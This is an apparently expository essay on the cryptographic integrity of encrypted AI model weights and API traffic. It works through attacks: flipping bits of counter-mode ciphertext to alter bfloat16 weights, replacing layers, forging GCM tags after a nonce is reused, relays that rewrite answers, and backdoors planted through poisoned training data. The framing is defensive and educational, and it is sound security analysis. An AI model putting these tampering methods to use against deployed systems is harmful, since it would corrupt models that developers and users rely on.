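# Integrity and provenance of encrypted model weights and AI API traffic

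## What encryption promises, and what integrity, authenticity and provenance add

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large language model. Anyone with the weight file and enough computing power can run the model, so developers encrypt the file when they store or send it. Most users instead send text to an application programming interface (API), a network service that runs the model and returns its answer, and encryption hides that traffic too. But encryption by itself only hides data. It does not show whether the data has been altered, who produced it, or which model gave an answer.

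Suppose a company has adapted a language model to its own documents. It encrypts the weights, keeps the key, and stores the encrypted file with a cloud host. Its servers fetch the file, decrypt it and run the model. For harder questions, the company uses another firm's model through an API. It connects to that API through a relay, a third-party service that ends the company's encrypted connection and opens another to the model provider.

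An attacker who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key can't read the weights, but can still delete the file, replace it with an older encrypted version, or overwrite parts of it. With some ciphers, changing the encrypted file produces a related change in the decrypted weights, a property cryptographers call malleability. If the company encrypted only the weights, the attacker can also rewrite anything stored with them, including the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), and any code. If the loading software also accepts unencrypted files, the attacker can put their own unencrypted model in the folder. This is called a downgrade, the removal of a protection so that the receiver falls back to accepting unprotected data.

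On the API path, the TLS protocol encrypts and authenticates each connection between two network endpoints, so an outsider who taps the network between the company and the relay can do little more than delay or cut the connection. But the relay is one of the endpoints. Its operator, or anyone who breaks into it, can read every prompt, change the answers, pass the question to a cheaper model, or return a stored answer from last week. None of this requires a key belonging to the company or the provider.

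### Five properties

| Property | Meaning | A failure in the company's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality | Nobody without the key can read the data | The relay's operator reads the company's prompts |
| Integrity | The receiver detects any change to the data | The servers load weights with overwritten bytes and report no error |
| Authenticity | The data came from the party it claims to come from | The servers run a model that the attacker made, as if it were the company's |
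| Provenance | A checkable record shows where an artefact or response came from and how it was made | The company cannot show which model wrote an API answer |
| Freshness | The data is the current version, not an old valid one played back | The servers load last year's weights, with a flaw the company has since fixed |

Other texts define these terms differently. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, adopts an intelligence-community definition in which data integrity includes provenance and lineage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, defines integrity more broadly still, as freedom from any secret or unauthorised modification that could compromise a system's behaviour, including through poisoned training data.

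Cryptography cannot guarantee that much. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the file has perfect integrity and authenticity in the table's sense, but the model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who found that just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

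### Hashes, tags, signatures and trust anchors

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. (An ordinary checksum, built to catch transmission errors, lacks this second property.) Computing a hash requires no key, so an attacker who can write to the company's storage can replace the model, compute the replacement's hash, and overwrite the old hash if it is stored in the same place. The replacement then passes the hash check. A hash protects the model only if the verifier gets the reference value from somewhere the attacker cannot write. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance that the NSA and partner agencies issued in April 2024, recommends keeping hash values and encryption keys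 in a vault or hardware security module, apart from the archived model.

An authentication tag adds a secret key k, shared by the sender and receiver. The sender computes the tag t = MAC(k, m), where MAC stands for message authentication code, and sends it with the message m. The receiver recomputes the tag from k and the received message, and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Without k, an attacker can do little better than guess, with one chance in 2^128 for a 128-bit tag. Authenticated encryption produces such a tag along with the ciphertext. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If twenty of the company's servers hold k, an attacker who breaks into one can forge a file that the other nineteen accept, and an auditor can't tell from the tag which server made it.

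Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature usually covers a hash or a manifest, which lists an artefact's files with the hash of each. Signatures suit weights that thousands of strangers download, because those people can verify a signature without being able to forge one. A signature does not hide a file's contents, so a secret file also needs encryption. It also does not guarantee freshness, because last year's signature remains valid, as does last year's tag. Detecting a replay requires the signer to include a version number in the signed data and the verifier to learn the current number through a channel the attacker does not control.

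All of this depends on the verifier having the right public key. If the company's servers take the key from the same folder as the model, the attacker can replace the model, signature and key together, and the check will still pass. A trust anchor is the key or identity that a verifier accepts in advance, by a route the attacker does not control. Google (2025), announcing a library for signing models, wrote that users can verify that the model in an application is exactly the one its developers created. That is true only if the user has the right trust anchor. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the announcement of the same release by the open-source signing project Sigstore, includes a usage example in which the verifier must enter the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. If a user copies that identity from a forged web page, the check will pass for the wrong model.

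### Who holds the keys along the way

Weights and API traffic both pass through several parties. The table traces first the weights and then an API call through an ordinary deployment.

| Step | Who holds keys | Who can read plaintext |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights: training | The developer, for its disks | The training staff, and usually whoever administers the machines |
| Weights: storage | The company, if it encrypts before upload; otherwise the host | The key holder |
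| Weights: distribution | The two ends of each TLS connection | Both ends, unless the file itself is encrypted |
| Weights: loading | The server that fetches the decryption key | That server's software and administrators |
| Weights: accelerator memory | Normally nobody, since the weights lie there unencrypted | Software and administrators with sufficient rights on the machine |
| API: client | The company, for its connection to the relay | The company |
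| API: relay | The relay, for both connections | The relay's operator |
| API: provider | The provider, for its connection to the relay | The provider |
| API: model | Normally nobody; the answer carries no signature | The provider's serving software and administrators |

How well encryption in storage protects against tampering depends partly on who does the encrypting. Cloud hosts commonly encrypt customers' files automatically, with keys that the host manages. An attacker who steals upload credentials doesn't need those keys, because the host encrypts any file uploaded through the normal interface. Authenticated encryption would not help, because the host would put a valid tag on the attacker's file.

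The most detailed public advice on protecting keys and plaintext comes from a report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels. Level 1 requires encryption of at least 128-bit strength in storage and over untrusted networks. Level 2 raises the minimum for storage to 256 bits and requires all keys to be kept in a key management system. From level 3, weights and their keys must be kept on dedicated machines, and even authorised staff must work through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability tools, don't meet this requirement because they give full access to the weights.

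Level 4 covers the last step, when the weights are decrypted in memory. For this step RAND proposes a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. The TEE would generate the key and never release it, and would run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights and outputs nothing but the model's response. RAND noted in 2024 that the TEEs then available for graphics processors lacked protection against physical attack. Code signing is an integrity measure, but here it protects secrecy, because altered code inside the TEE could output the weights.

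API customers have less evidence to check. An API key is a credential, like a password, that identifies the paying customer. It does not encrypt or authenticate the answer. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises operators to secure exposed APIs with HTTPS (web traffic over TLS) and to monitor the model's architecture and configuration for unauthorised changes. Both measures are sensible, but only the provider can monitor the model. If the traffic passes through a relay, both connections can use HTTPS while the relay's operator rewrites the text, and the customer sees only that it came from an authenticated relay.

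### Theft and tampering in the guidance

RAND limited its report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, leaving out integrity although it called it important. As a result, some of its suggested measures guard only against theft. One set-up for researchers is a server with an input-only interface for code and data and a separate output limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take nearly three centuries to copy out. The cap does not stop an attacker from changing the weights in place, because it limits only what leaves the server. Other measures help against both theft and tampering, including approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code, and logs that nobody can edit.

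RAND reasons that once a developer has published a model, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it. That is clearly right if the aim is to prevent theft, but nearly the opposite is true if the aim is to prevent tampering, because a public model is hosted on many mirrors and many people load it without any contact with its developer.

RAND comes close to the subject once. Level 3 calls for a "gold image", a read-only, hashed reference copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights, and for frequent comparison of running software against it. RAND adds that the same method could also support the integrity of the whole system, but does not elaborate. The reference copy it describes covers software but not the weights.

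Two years later, Banerjee and Aarne found that integrity still had no equivalent of RAND's framework, with no map of the threats, security levels or concrete defensive advice. They rank poisoned training data first and direct edits to weights much lower, because they consider edits easy to detect. For example, setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise raises the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, above the value the developer logged with the checkpoint.

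This is persuasive when the edits are blunt and the defender has the logs and reruns the validation. The company in the example could do that for its own model, but servers that fetch and load a file don't normally run such a test, and an edit chosen to leave the loss unchanged would pass it anyway. Banerjee and Aarne do worry about a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. Against that they recommend checksums of the weights, signed checkpoints and a provenance check at each stage of development. The signature is the most important of these, because an adversary who can swap the model can often swap an unsigned checksum too.

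Government guidance has moved unevenly towards integrity. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each artefact, but gives the example of encrypting weight files in safetensors, a common format, to protect both their integrity and their confidentiality. Encryption protects integrity only if it is authenticated. A year later, NSA and its partners were more careful, listing hashes, signatures and encryption as three separate practices. They also asked that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and recommended a signed, append-only ledger of changes so that no single party can alter the data undetected.

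However, they are about data for training and operating AI systems. For a foundation model from another firm, they ask for the developer's assurance that its training data contained nothing known to be compromised, which a customer cannot verify by computation.

The newest joint guidance concerns supply chains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which first published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026, warns that pre-trained models can already be compromised when they are acquired. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, has about three pages each on training data and models, but less than one on third-party services, the heading that presumably covers a relay.

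By 2026, official advice names most of the right mechanisms for stored artefacts but offers rather little for the API path. Naming a mechanism does not settle what it guarantees, so this section examines what encryption, authenticated encryption, digital signatures and hardware attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software is running) each establish about a set of weights or an API answer, and what each leaves open. Proofs can answer part of this, under stated assumptions about keys and attackers. Protocols that broke in use and attacks on real TEE hardware show where such assumptions failed. Experiments can measure how much harm a small change to stored weights can do. The specifications of file formats and signing schemes define what a successful check covers, while incident reports, measurements of live relays and trials of proposed defences help show whether anyone makes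 the check and what resources it takes.

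## What cryptographic theory proves about altering encrypted data

A cryptographic security proof shows that if the key is secret and the underlying cipher is sound, an attacker with specified abilities has only a tiny probability of reaching a specified goal. The choice of goal matters a great deal for model weights, because some widely used ciphers are proven to stop an attacker from reading the data but still let anyone who can write to the file change that data predictably.

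### Changing a weight without the key

Take the company's encrypted model from the earlier example, and suppose the company used AES in counter mode. AES is a block cipher, which uses a key k to turn any 128-bit block into another 128-bit block. In counter mode the data itself never goes through AES. The sender encrypts a running counter instead, and uses the output as a keystream K, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without k. The sender then combines the plaintext P with the keystream by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

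C = P ⊕ K

The receiver generates the same keystream K and computes C ⊕ K, which gives back the plaintext P. Suppose an attacker replaces C with C ⊕ D, where D has a 1 only at the positions the attacker wants to flip. The receiver then computes C ⊕ D ⊕ K = P ⊕ D, which is the plaintext with exactly those bits flipped.

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. In this format the weight 0.5 is 0x3F00 in hexadecimal. If the keystream at that position happens to be 0xA1C7, the stored ciphertext is 0x3F00 ⊕ 0xA1C7 = 0x9EC7. An attacker who sees only 0x9EC7 learns nothing about the weight, but can still flip any of its bits:

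| Bit flipped | Ciphertext | Decrypts to | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0x9EC7 | 0x3F00 | 0.5 |
| 0 (lowest fraction bit) | 0x9EC6 | 0x3F01 | about 0.504 |
| 15 (sign) | 0x1EC7 | 0xBF00 | −0.5 |
| 14 (highest exponent bit) | 0xDEC7 | 0x7F00 | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The attacker doesn't need to know the weight to do serious damage. For any ordinary nonzero weight between −1 and 1, which covers most weights in a language model, flipping bit 14 multiplies the weight by 2^128. (What such changes do to a model's behaviour is a matter for experiment, and a later section covers it.)

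If the company started from a public model, the attacker knows much more. Fine-tuning often leaves some layers unchanged, so the attacker knows P exactly at those positions. They can compute the keystream as K = C ⊕ P and then store K ⊕ P′ for any new value P′. This lets them replace a whole layer with weights of their choice, which the company's servers will decrypt without raising an error.

Where fine-tuning did change the weights, the attacker knows them only approximately, which is usually good enough. Suppose the public weight is 0.5, or 0x3F00, and the attacker wants to turn the company's version into 2.0, or 0x4000. They apply the difference, 0x3F00 ⊕ 0x4000 = 0x7F00. If fine-tuning raised the weight slightly to 0x3F01, the result is 0x4001, or about 2.02. If it lowered the weight slightly to 0x3EFF, about 0.498, the result is 0x41FF, or almost 32. The second result is far off because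 a small change that crosses a power of two can alter many bits at once. The attacker can avoid most such misses by picking weights that are not close to a power of two.

Other ways of using a block cipher give the attacker less control. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the sender XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender XORs it with an extra value called the initialisation vector (IV). If an attacker flips a bit in one ciphertext block, that block decrypts to garbage and the same bit flips in the next plaintext block. A 128-bit block contains eight bfloat16 weights, so making one precise change garbles the eight weights in the preceding block. Flipping a bit of the IV, however, flips the same bit of the first plaintext block and garbles nothing.

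XTS, a mode common in disk encryption, removes even this much control. It encrypts each block separately, using the block's position, so any change to a ciphertext block garbles all eight weights in that block and leaves the other blocks unchanged. This is better than counter mode but still doesn't provide integrity, because XTS has no authentication tag and the receiver loads the garbled weights. Half of all bfloat16 bit patterns represent either a value of magnitude 2 or more or no valid number, so a garbled block has a 255 in 256 chance of containing at least one. An attacker who kept an old copy of the file can also put an old block back in its original position, and it will decrypt correctly if the company hasn't changed the key.

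### Secrecy and integrity as games

Cryptographers define "can't read" and "can't alter" precisely with a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more often than by guessing.

The usual game for secrecy is IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack:

1. The challenger picks a random key and a secret random bit b.
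2. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length, (m0, m1), as many as they like. For each pair the challenger returns an encryption of m0 if b is 0, or of m1 if b is 1.
3. The attacker guesses b.

Always guessing 0 wins half the time, so the attacker's success is measured by how far their chance of winning exceeds one half. The IND-CPA definition is demanding because the attacker picks the messages and only has to learn a single bit. Counter mode meets it, provided the sender never reuses a counter value. But the attacker in this game cannot submit altered ciphertexts, so IND-CPA security does not cover what happens when someone alters one.

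The game for integrity is INT-CTXT, integrity of ciphertexts. The challenger again picks a random key and encrypts any messages the attacker asks for. To win, the attacker must produce a ciphertext that the receiver accepts and that the challenger never produced. The attacker can beat counter mode with a single request, by flipping one bit of the ciphertext that comes back and submitting the result. The receiver accepts it because in counter mode every string of bits decrypts to something.

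A weaker version, INT-PTXT (integrity of plaintexts), counts a win only if the altered ciphertext decrypts to a message the challenger never encrypted. Altered ciphertexts that decrypt to an already encrypted message still matter for secrecy, as the next result shows.

### Combining encryption with a tag

The natural repair for counter mode is to add an authentication tag, which can be done in three obvious ways. In *Authenticated Encryption*, Bellare and Namprempre (2000) determined which guarantees each way provides, assuming only that the encryption is IND-CPA secure and the tag is unforgeable. They proved the guarantees that hold and gave a counterexample for each one that can fail.

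| Order | What the sender transmits | IND-CPA | INT-PTXT | INT-CTXT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt-and-MAC | Enc(m) and MAC(m) | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
| MAC-then-encrypt | Enc(m with MAC(m)) | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Enc(m) and MAC(Enc(m)) | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The last entry requires a slightly stronger tag algorithm, one that also stops an attacker from finding a second valid tag for an old message. Common tag algorithms have this property.

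Encrypt-and-MAC can fail on secrecy because an unforgeable tag doesn't have to hide the message. Most tag algorithms give the same tag for the same message every time, so an observer can see when a message repeats. Encrypted model files can have a similar leak if a company publishes the SHA-256 hash of the unencrypted weights next to the encrypted file. Anyone who suspects that the file is a certain public model can hash that model and compare the hashes.

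The problem with MAC-then-encrypt, in which the sender computes a tag on the message and encrypts the message and tag together, is less obvious. *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) gives an example using a cipher that first encodes each message bit as two bits. A 0 becomes 00, and a 1 becomes either 01 or 10, chosen arbitrarily. The cipher then XORs the result with a random pad. The decoder treats 11 as an error. If the pad is truly random, this cipher has perfect secrecy, the strongest form of secrecy.

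The attacker intercepts the ciphertext and flips both bits of one pair. If the original message bit was 1, then 01 becomes 10 or the reverse. Both pairs decode to 1, so the message is unchanged, the tag is correct and the receiver accepts. If the bit was 0, then 00 becomes 11, and the receiver rejects. The attacker can therefore learn the bit by checking for an error message or a failed login. If the same password is sent many times, the attacker can recover it one bit at a time.

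Every altered ciphertext that the receiver accepts in this attack decrypts to what the sender wrote, so INT-PTXT holds throughout. The attacker learns the secret from how the receiver reacts to the altered ciphertexts. Krawczyk points out that the tag makes this worse, because applications tend to report a failed tag more visibly than a slightly odd message.

In encrypt-then-MAC, the receiver checks the tag on the ciphertext before decrypting anything. Any altered ciphertext fails this check, whatever its contents, so a rejection reveals nothing about the plaintext. The tag can't leak the message either, because the sender computes it from the ciphertext, which the attacker can already see. A scheme that satisfies both IND-CPA and INT-CTXT also resists attackers who can request decryptions of ciphertexts they have altered, because the receiver rejects every such request.

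Krawczyk describes the full construction, which he and Ran Canetti had earlier proved secure. The two parties derive separate keys for encryption and the tag. Each message gets a unique identifier, such as a sequence number, and the sender transmits the identifier, the ciphertext y = Enc(m), and the tag MAC(identifier, y). The receiver rejects any message whose identifier it has seen before, so a replayed message fails even though its tag is valid.

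Krawczyk proved that MAC-then-encrypt, the order used by the web's SSL protocol, is still secure if the cipher is CBC with a sound block cipher or a plain stream cipher such as counter mode. But he warned that this security is fragile, because his broken example differs from a safe stream cipher only by a harmless-looking encoding step. His proof for CBC also assumes random IVs and leaves out the padding that real protocols add. Attackers later exploited both gaps in deployed versions of SSL.

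Most engineers took the lesson "encrypt, then MAC" from these papers. In 2014 Namprempre, Rogaway and Shrimpton argued in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* that this slogan is too simple. The original theorem treats the IV as a random value that forms part of the ciphertext, whereas real ciphers take it as a separate input. The international standard ISO 19772 cited Bellare and Namprempre to support its encrypt-then-MAC scheme, but the scheme did not require a random IV or include the IV in the data that the tag covers. This made it trivial to break. With CBC, for example, an attacker could change the first eight weights of a bfloat16 file exactly as they wished by flipping bits in the IV, and the tag would still be valid.

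Namprempre and colleagues examined 180 ways of combining a tag with an encryption scheme that takes an IV or nonce, and found most of them insecure or meaningless. *Reconsidering Generic Composition: the Tag-then-Encrypt case* (Berti, Pereira and Peters, 2018) gives the count as 12 secure, 164 insecure and 4 unresolved. Some of the secure ones compute the tag from the plaintext, so encrypt-then-MAC isn't the only safe order once the details are specified. I don't think this makes it safe for developers to combine the parts by intuition, though, because about 90% of the combinations are insecure.

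### How AES-GCM works

Most developers now avoid the problem by using a single algorithm that both encrypts and authenticates data. Rogaway's *Authenticated-Encryption with Associated-Data* traces this approach to block-cipher modes, beginning with Charanjit Jutla's work, that interwove secrecy and authenticity. The most popular such algorithm today is AES-GCM, which combines AES in counter mode with a tag on the ciphertext. NIST, the US standards institute, specified it in 2007 in Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*.

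The sender starts with a key k, a plaintext P, a nonce N (normally 96 bits) and, optionally, associated data A. Associated data is information that the tag protects but that stays readable. Writing E_k for AES under the key k, encryption goes as follows:

1. Compute H = E_k(0), the encryption of a block of zeros. H stays secret and is the key for the tag.
2. Form a starting block J0 from the nonce, followed by 31 zeros and a 1.
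3. Encrypt P in counter mode, starting from the counter value after J0. This gives the ciphertext C.
4. Line up the associated data, the ciphertext and a final block that records both lengths, padding with zeros where needed. Call the resulting 128-bit blocks X1 to Xm.
5. Compute GHASH = X1·H^m ⊕ X2·H^(m−1) ⊕ … ⊕ Xm·H. The multiplication here is in a finite field, a number system with 2^128 elements in which division also works.
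6. Compute the tag T = E_k(J0) ⊕ GHASH, and shorten it if the application uses shorter tags.

The receiver recomputes the tag from the received ciphertext and outputs the plaintext only if this tag matches the one received. Otherwise it returns an error.

For a file with two ciphertext blocks and no associated data, GHASH is C1·H³ ⊕ C2·H² ⊕ L·H, where L is the length block. If the bit-14 attack changes C1 by D, the correct tag changes by D·H³. The attacker knows D but not H, so they can't work out the new tag. Longer files give the attacker a slightly better chance, because they can choose a change for which up to m different values of H would make the forgery succeed. The chance per attempt is therefore about m in 2^128, or about 1 in 2^96 for the longest message GCM allows, which is still negligible.

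That longest message is just under 64 gibibytes, or about 69 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion bfloat16 weights takes 140 gigabytes, so its owner must split it into pieces, and the file format must then protect their order and completeness. Because checking a large message takes time, developers may also be tempted to use decrypted weights before the final tag check finishes. A loader that does this has only the protection of plain counter mode until the check completes.

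Associated data is useful for weights because it ties a ciphertext to its context. NIST's examples are network addresses, sequence numbers and protocol versions. For a model file, the company could include the model's name, its version and the name of each layer. If an attacker then copied one layer's valid ciphertext over another's, the check would fail because the loader would compute the tag with a different layer name from the one used in encryption. This only works if the loader supplies the name it expects. If it accepts whatever name is in the file, the attacker can move the name along with the ciphertext.

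### When a nonce repeats

All of this depends on never using a nonce twice under one key. Suppose the company encrypts two files with the same key and nonce. Both tags contain the same value E_k(J0), so it cancels when the attacker XORs them:

T ⊕ T′ = GHASH(A, C) ⊕ GHASH(A′, C′)

The attacker can see everything in this equation except H. It is a polynomial equation in H, and standard methods solve it quickly, leaving a limited number of candidates that another message or a trial forgery can narrow down. With H, the attacker can take any ciphertext and tag they have seen under that key, change the ciphertext and correct the tag to match, so they can again exploit the malleability of counter mode. Antoine Joux pointed this out soon after GCM was proposed, according to *Twisted Polynomials and Forgery Attacks on GCM*.

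Using the same keystream for both files also weakens secrecy, because C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′. If the files are two checkpoints of one model, the zeros in this XOR show which weights stayed the same. An attacker who already knows one checkpoint can read the other.

NIST describes nonce uniqueness as "almost as important as the secrecy of the key". It requires the chance of any repeat under one key to be at most 1 in 2^32. Approved methods include a device number followed by a counter, and a random nonce with at most 2^32 encryptions per key. A company that splits its 140-gigabyte model into one-megabyte pieces would use 140,000 nonces per copy, so at that limit a key would last for about 30,000 copies. Running out is therefore unlikely. Software mistakes are a more realistic worry, such as a fixed nonce, or a counter that returns to an old value when someone restores a machine from a backup. NIST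 requires that a loss of power not cause a repeat, and asks for a new key if the system can't guarantee this.

Several alternatives to AES-GCM reduce the risk from repeated nonces. The Internet Research Task Force has published AES-GCM-SIV, which derives the tag from the nonce and the plaintext and then uses the tag to start the keystream. Two different messages under the same nonce therefore get different keystreams, and reusing a nonce reveals only whether the messages were identical. However, the sender must go through the data twice. *Double Nonce Derive Key AES-GCM (DNDK-GCM)* (Gueron, 2025) proposes a variant with 24-byte random nonces, which are long enough that accidental collisions are not a practical concern.

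NIST is also revising GCM. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) confirms that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, and proposes a wider version with 256-bit blocks and 192-bit nonces. As of June 2026, there was no draft text.

### What a valid tag leaves open

If the company's implementation is sound and its nonces are unique, a valid tag shows that someone with the key produced the ciphertext. In the INT-CTXT game the attacker never has the key, so the proofs don't cover attacks by people who do.

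When customers share a developer's key, any one of them can alter the model's weights, re-encrypt them and pass the result to the others as the developer's. Developers commonly encrypt the weights once under a data key, then encrypt that data key separately for each customer. This doesn't prevent forgery, because every customer still ends up with the same data key. Giving each customer a copy encrypted under a different key does prevent it, but requires storing many copies. A digital signature by the developer prevents it without the extra storage.

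If a developer signs only the GCM tag, a licensee who has k can change the weights without invalidating the signature. NIST warns that GHASH, the function used to compute the tag, is not a cryptographic hash function on its own, so the tag is not a reliable fingerprint of the file. The licensee can compute H, change some weights, and then solve a simple equation for one remaining block so that the tag stays the same.

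The guarantee also does not cover replay, because an attacker wins the INT-CTXT game only with a ciphertext that the challenger never produced. Krawczyk's construction rejects replays because both ends of a connection track identifiers. A server that loads a file after a restart has no record of those identifiers, so it needs a separate version check.

GCM also lacks key commitment. A ciphertext will fail to open under a random wrong key, but someone who chooses the keys and ciphertext together can make one that opens under two keys. The tag formula is linear in each ciphertext block, so a person who knows both keys can adjust one block to make the same tag valid under both. The file then opens without error under either key, but gives a different plaintext for each.

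For a model, the attacker would be a dishonest supplier who gives an auditor and a customer the same encrypted file, with the same hash, but different keys. Both tag checks pass, and the two recipients decrypt the file to different contents. Making both versions work as models would be harder, because in counter mode the two plaintexts differ by the XOR of the two keystreams. Where one version has chosen content, the other has noise, so the file format would need regions that the loader ignores. This makes the attack awkward, but an auditor who compares only ciphertext hashes shouldn't rely on that difficulty.

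Attackers can make more practical use of missing key commitment by guessing passwords. If a system derives keys from passwords, an attacker can build one ciphertext that decrypts under many candidate keys. Whether the system accepts it then shows whether the correct password is among those candidates. Random keys prevent this. Gueron's draft offers key commitment as an option, and a designer can also add it by storing a value derived from the key with a cryptographic hash, which the receiver checks before decrypting. The simplest remedy for the auditor and the customer is to compare hashes of the decrypted weights.

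Adding a signature to encryption creates new problems if the two don't refer to each other. Don Davis described these problems in a 2001 paper on standards for secure mail. Suppose a developer signs a model and then encrypts the signed file for licensee A. A can decrypt the file and encrypt it again for licensee B with the signature intact. The valid signature correctly tells B who made the model, but B may wrongly conclude that the developer sent it to B, when it was a test version meant only for A.

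If the developer instead encrypts first and then signs the ciphertext, an outsider can replace the signature with their own. The recipient may then credit the model to someone who has never been able to decrypt it. Davis's remedies amount to binding the two steps together, for instance by including the sender's and intended recipient's names in the signed data.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is malleable by design so that a server can compute on data it can't read. In the Paillier cryptosystem, for example, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their plaintexts, and raising a ciphertext to the power w gives an encryption of w times its plaintext. A client could send encryptions of the inputs 3 and 5 to a server that holds the weights 2 and 4. The server computes Enc(3)² · Enc(5)⁴, and the client decrypts the result to 2·3 + 4·5 = 26. Weighted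 sums like this make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

A server that used the wrong weights, such as 2 and 1, would return a ciphertext that decrypts to 11, and the client could not tell that anything was wrong. An ordinary authentication tag can't help, since it would reject every ciphertext the server computes, including the correct one. The client needs a separate proof that the server performed the agreed computation. That proof must also refer to a fixed set of weights, for example through a published cryptographic commitment, because otherwise the server could run the wrong model and still produce a valid proof.

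## Broken protocols in which encryption stood in for authentication

Engineers shipped protocols that encrypted data without authenticating it long before Bellare and Namprempre published their proofs, and some were still in use two decades later. In each of the six cases below, researchers attacked by altering ciphertext, without breaking the cipher. Because the integrity check was missing, they found a way to read data as well as change it.

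### WEP and the unkeyed checksum

WEP was the encryption built into early Wi-Fi networks. It was meant to hide traffic, keep strangers off the network and detect tampering, and its designers claimed that all three depended only on how hard it was to guess the key. To detect tampering, the sender appended a CRC-32 checksum c(M), an error-detecting code, to the message M. The sender then encrypted both with RC4, a cipher that XORs data with a keystream, as counter mode does. The designers assumed that an attacker who couldn't read the checksum couldn't change it to match an altered message.

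In 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that an attacker can change a WEP-encrypted message and correct its encrypted checksum without being detected. WEP's checksum, CRC-32, is linear, so c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D), where M is the message and D marks the bits to flip. A toy checksum that XORs the two halves of an eight-bit message has the same property. The message 1010 0110 has the checksum 1100. Flipping the fourth bit gives 1011 0110, which has the checksum 1101. The checksum has changed by 0001, which is the checksum of D, 0001 0000. The attacker can compute this change without knowing the message. They XOR the encrypted message with D and the encrypted checksum with c(D), and the two still match when the receiver decrypts them.

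A nonlinear checksum would have stopped this attack, but it would not have stopped an attacker from forging new packets. Anyone who knew the full contents of one encrypted packet could recover its keystream, as in counter mode, and use it to encrypt a new message with a correct checksum. Each packet carried a public IV that selected the keystream, but the standard required receivers to accept repeated IVs, so an attacker could reuse one recovered keystream indefinitely. An eavesdropper could get a keystream from the login procedure, in which the access point sent a random 128-byte challenge in the clear and the laptop returned it encrypted. Borisov and colleagues concluded that no unkeyed function could adequately replace the CRC, which also rules out SHA-256.

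An attacker could read traffic by changing a packet's encrypted destination address to that of a machine they controlled. The access point then decrypted the packet and forwarded it there. Where this was impossible, the attacker could flip chosen bits and watch whether the recipient acknowledged the packet. The recipient did so only if a second checksum inside the packet was valid, so each attempt revealed one bit of information about the plaintext.

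Borisov and colleagues carried out only the eavesdropping attacks, using ordinary wireless cards with altered driver settings. They expected active attacks to require modified card firmware, which they said would take a one-time effort. They derived the tampering results algebraically instead of testing them, but the algebra applied to every device that followed the standard. They recommended a keyed authentication code as the fix and advised companies, in the meantime, to treat the wireless network as hostile and put it outside the firewall.

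### IPsec and optional authentication

The same warning had been given about IPsec five years before WEP was broken. IPsec is a set of protocols that encrypt internet traffic between two computers or two offices. Its first version handled encryption and authentication separately, and users could choose encryption alone.

In *Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols*, Bellovin (1996) traced the lack of a separate integrity check to a common belief that a wrong decryption produces visible garbage. But IPsec used CBC mode, in which an attacker can splice together pieces of two messages encrypted under the same key and garble only the block after the splice.

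If machines A and B encrypt all traffic between them with one key, an attacker with ordinary accounts on both can read another user's messages. The attacker records an encrypted message from another user on A, sends a message to their own account on B, and swaps the recorded ciphertext into it. Machine B decrypts the result and delivers it to the attacker. Bellovin concluded that encryption without integrity checking is "all but useless" and urged that every system require both.

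The 1998 version of the standard cited Bellovin's paper and repeated its warning, but still required every implementation to support encryption alone, for performance and compatibility with existing systems. In 2006, Paterson and Yau reported in *Cryptography in Theory and Practice* that online tutorials were showing users how to set up this configuration. They also conceded that Bellovin's attacks had been easy to dismiss, since some required accounts on both machines and another recovered a single byte after the attacker had collected 2^24 suitable ciphertexts.

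Researchers built working attacks against two Linux machines connected as security gateways. Each gateway encrypts whole packets, including the inner address header, on behalf of the computers behind it. The attacker changes this inner header by flipping bits in the ciphertext. One attack rewrites the destination address, so the receiving gateway decrypts the packet and sends it to the attacker. Two others make the header invalid in a way that triggers an error message, in which Linux included about 500 bytes of the decrypted packet.

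One of the error-message attacks, run against a cipher with 64-bit blocks, needed 77,600 altered packets and 2.64 minutes on average over 100 runs. The other, run against AES, which has 128-bit blocks, needed 6.53 packets and 1.34 seconds on average over 1,000 runs. Key length made no difference, but AES did worse because an attacker can change the first block freely through the IV, and its larger first block contains more of the header.

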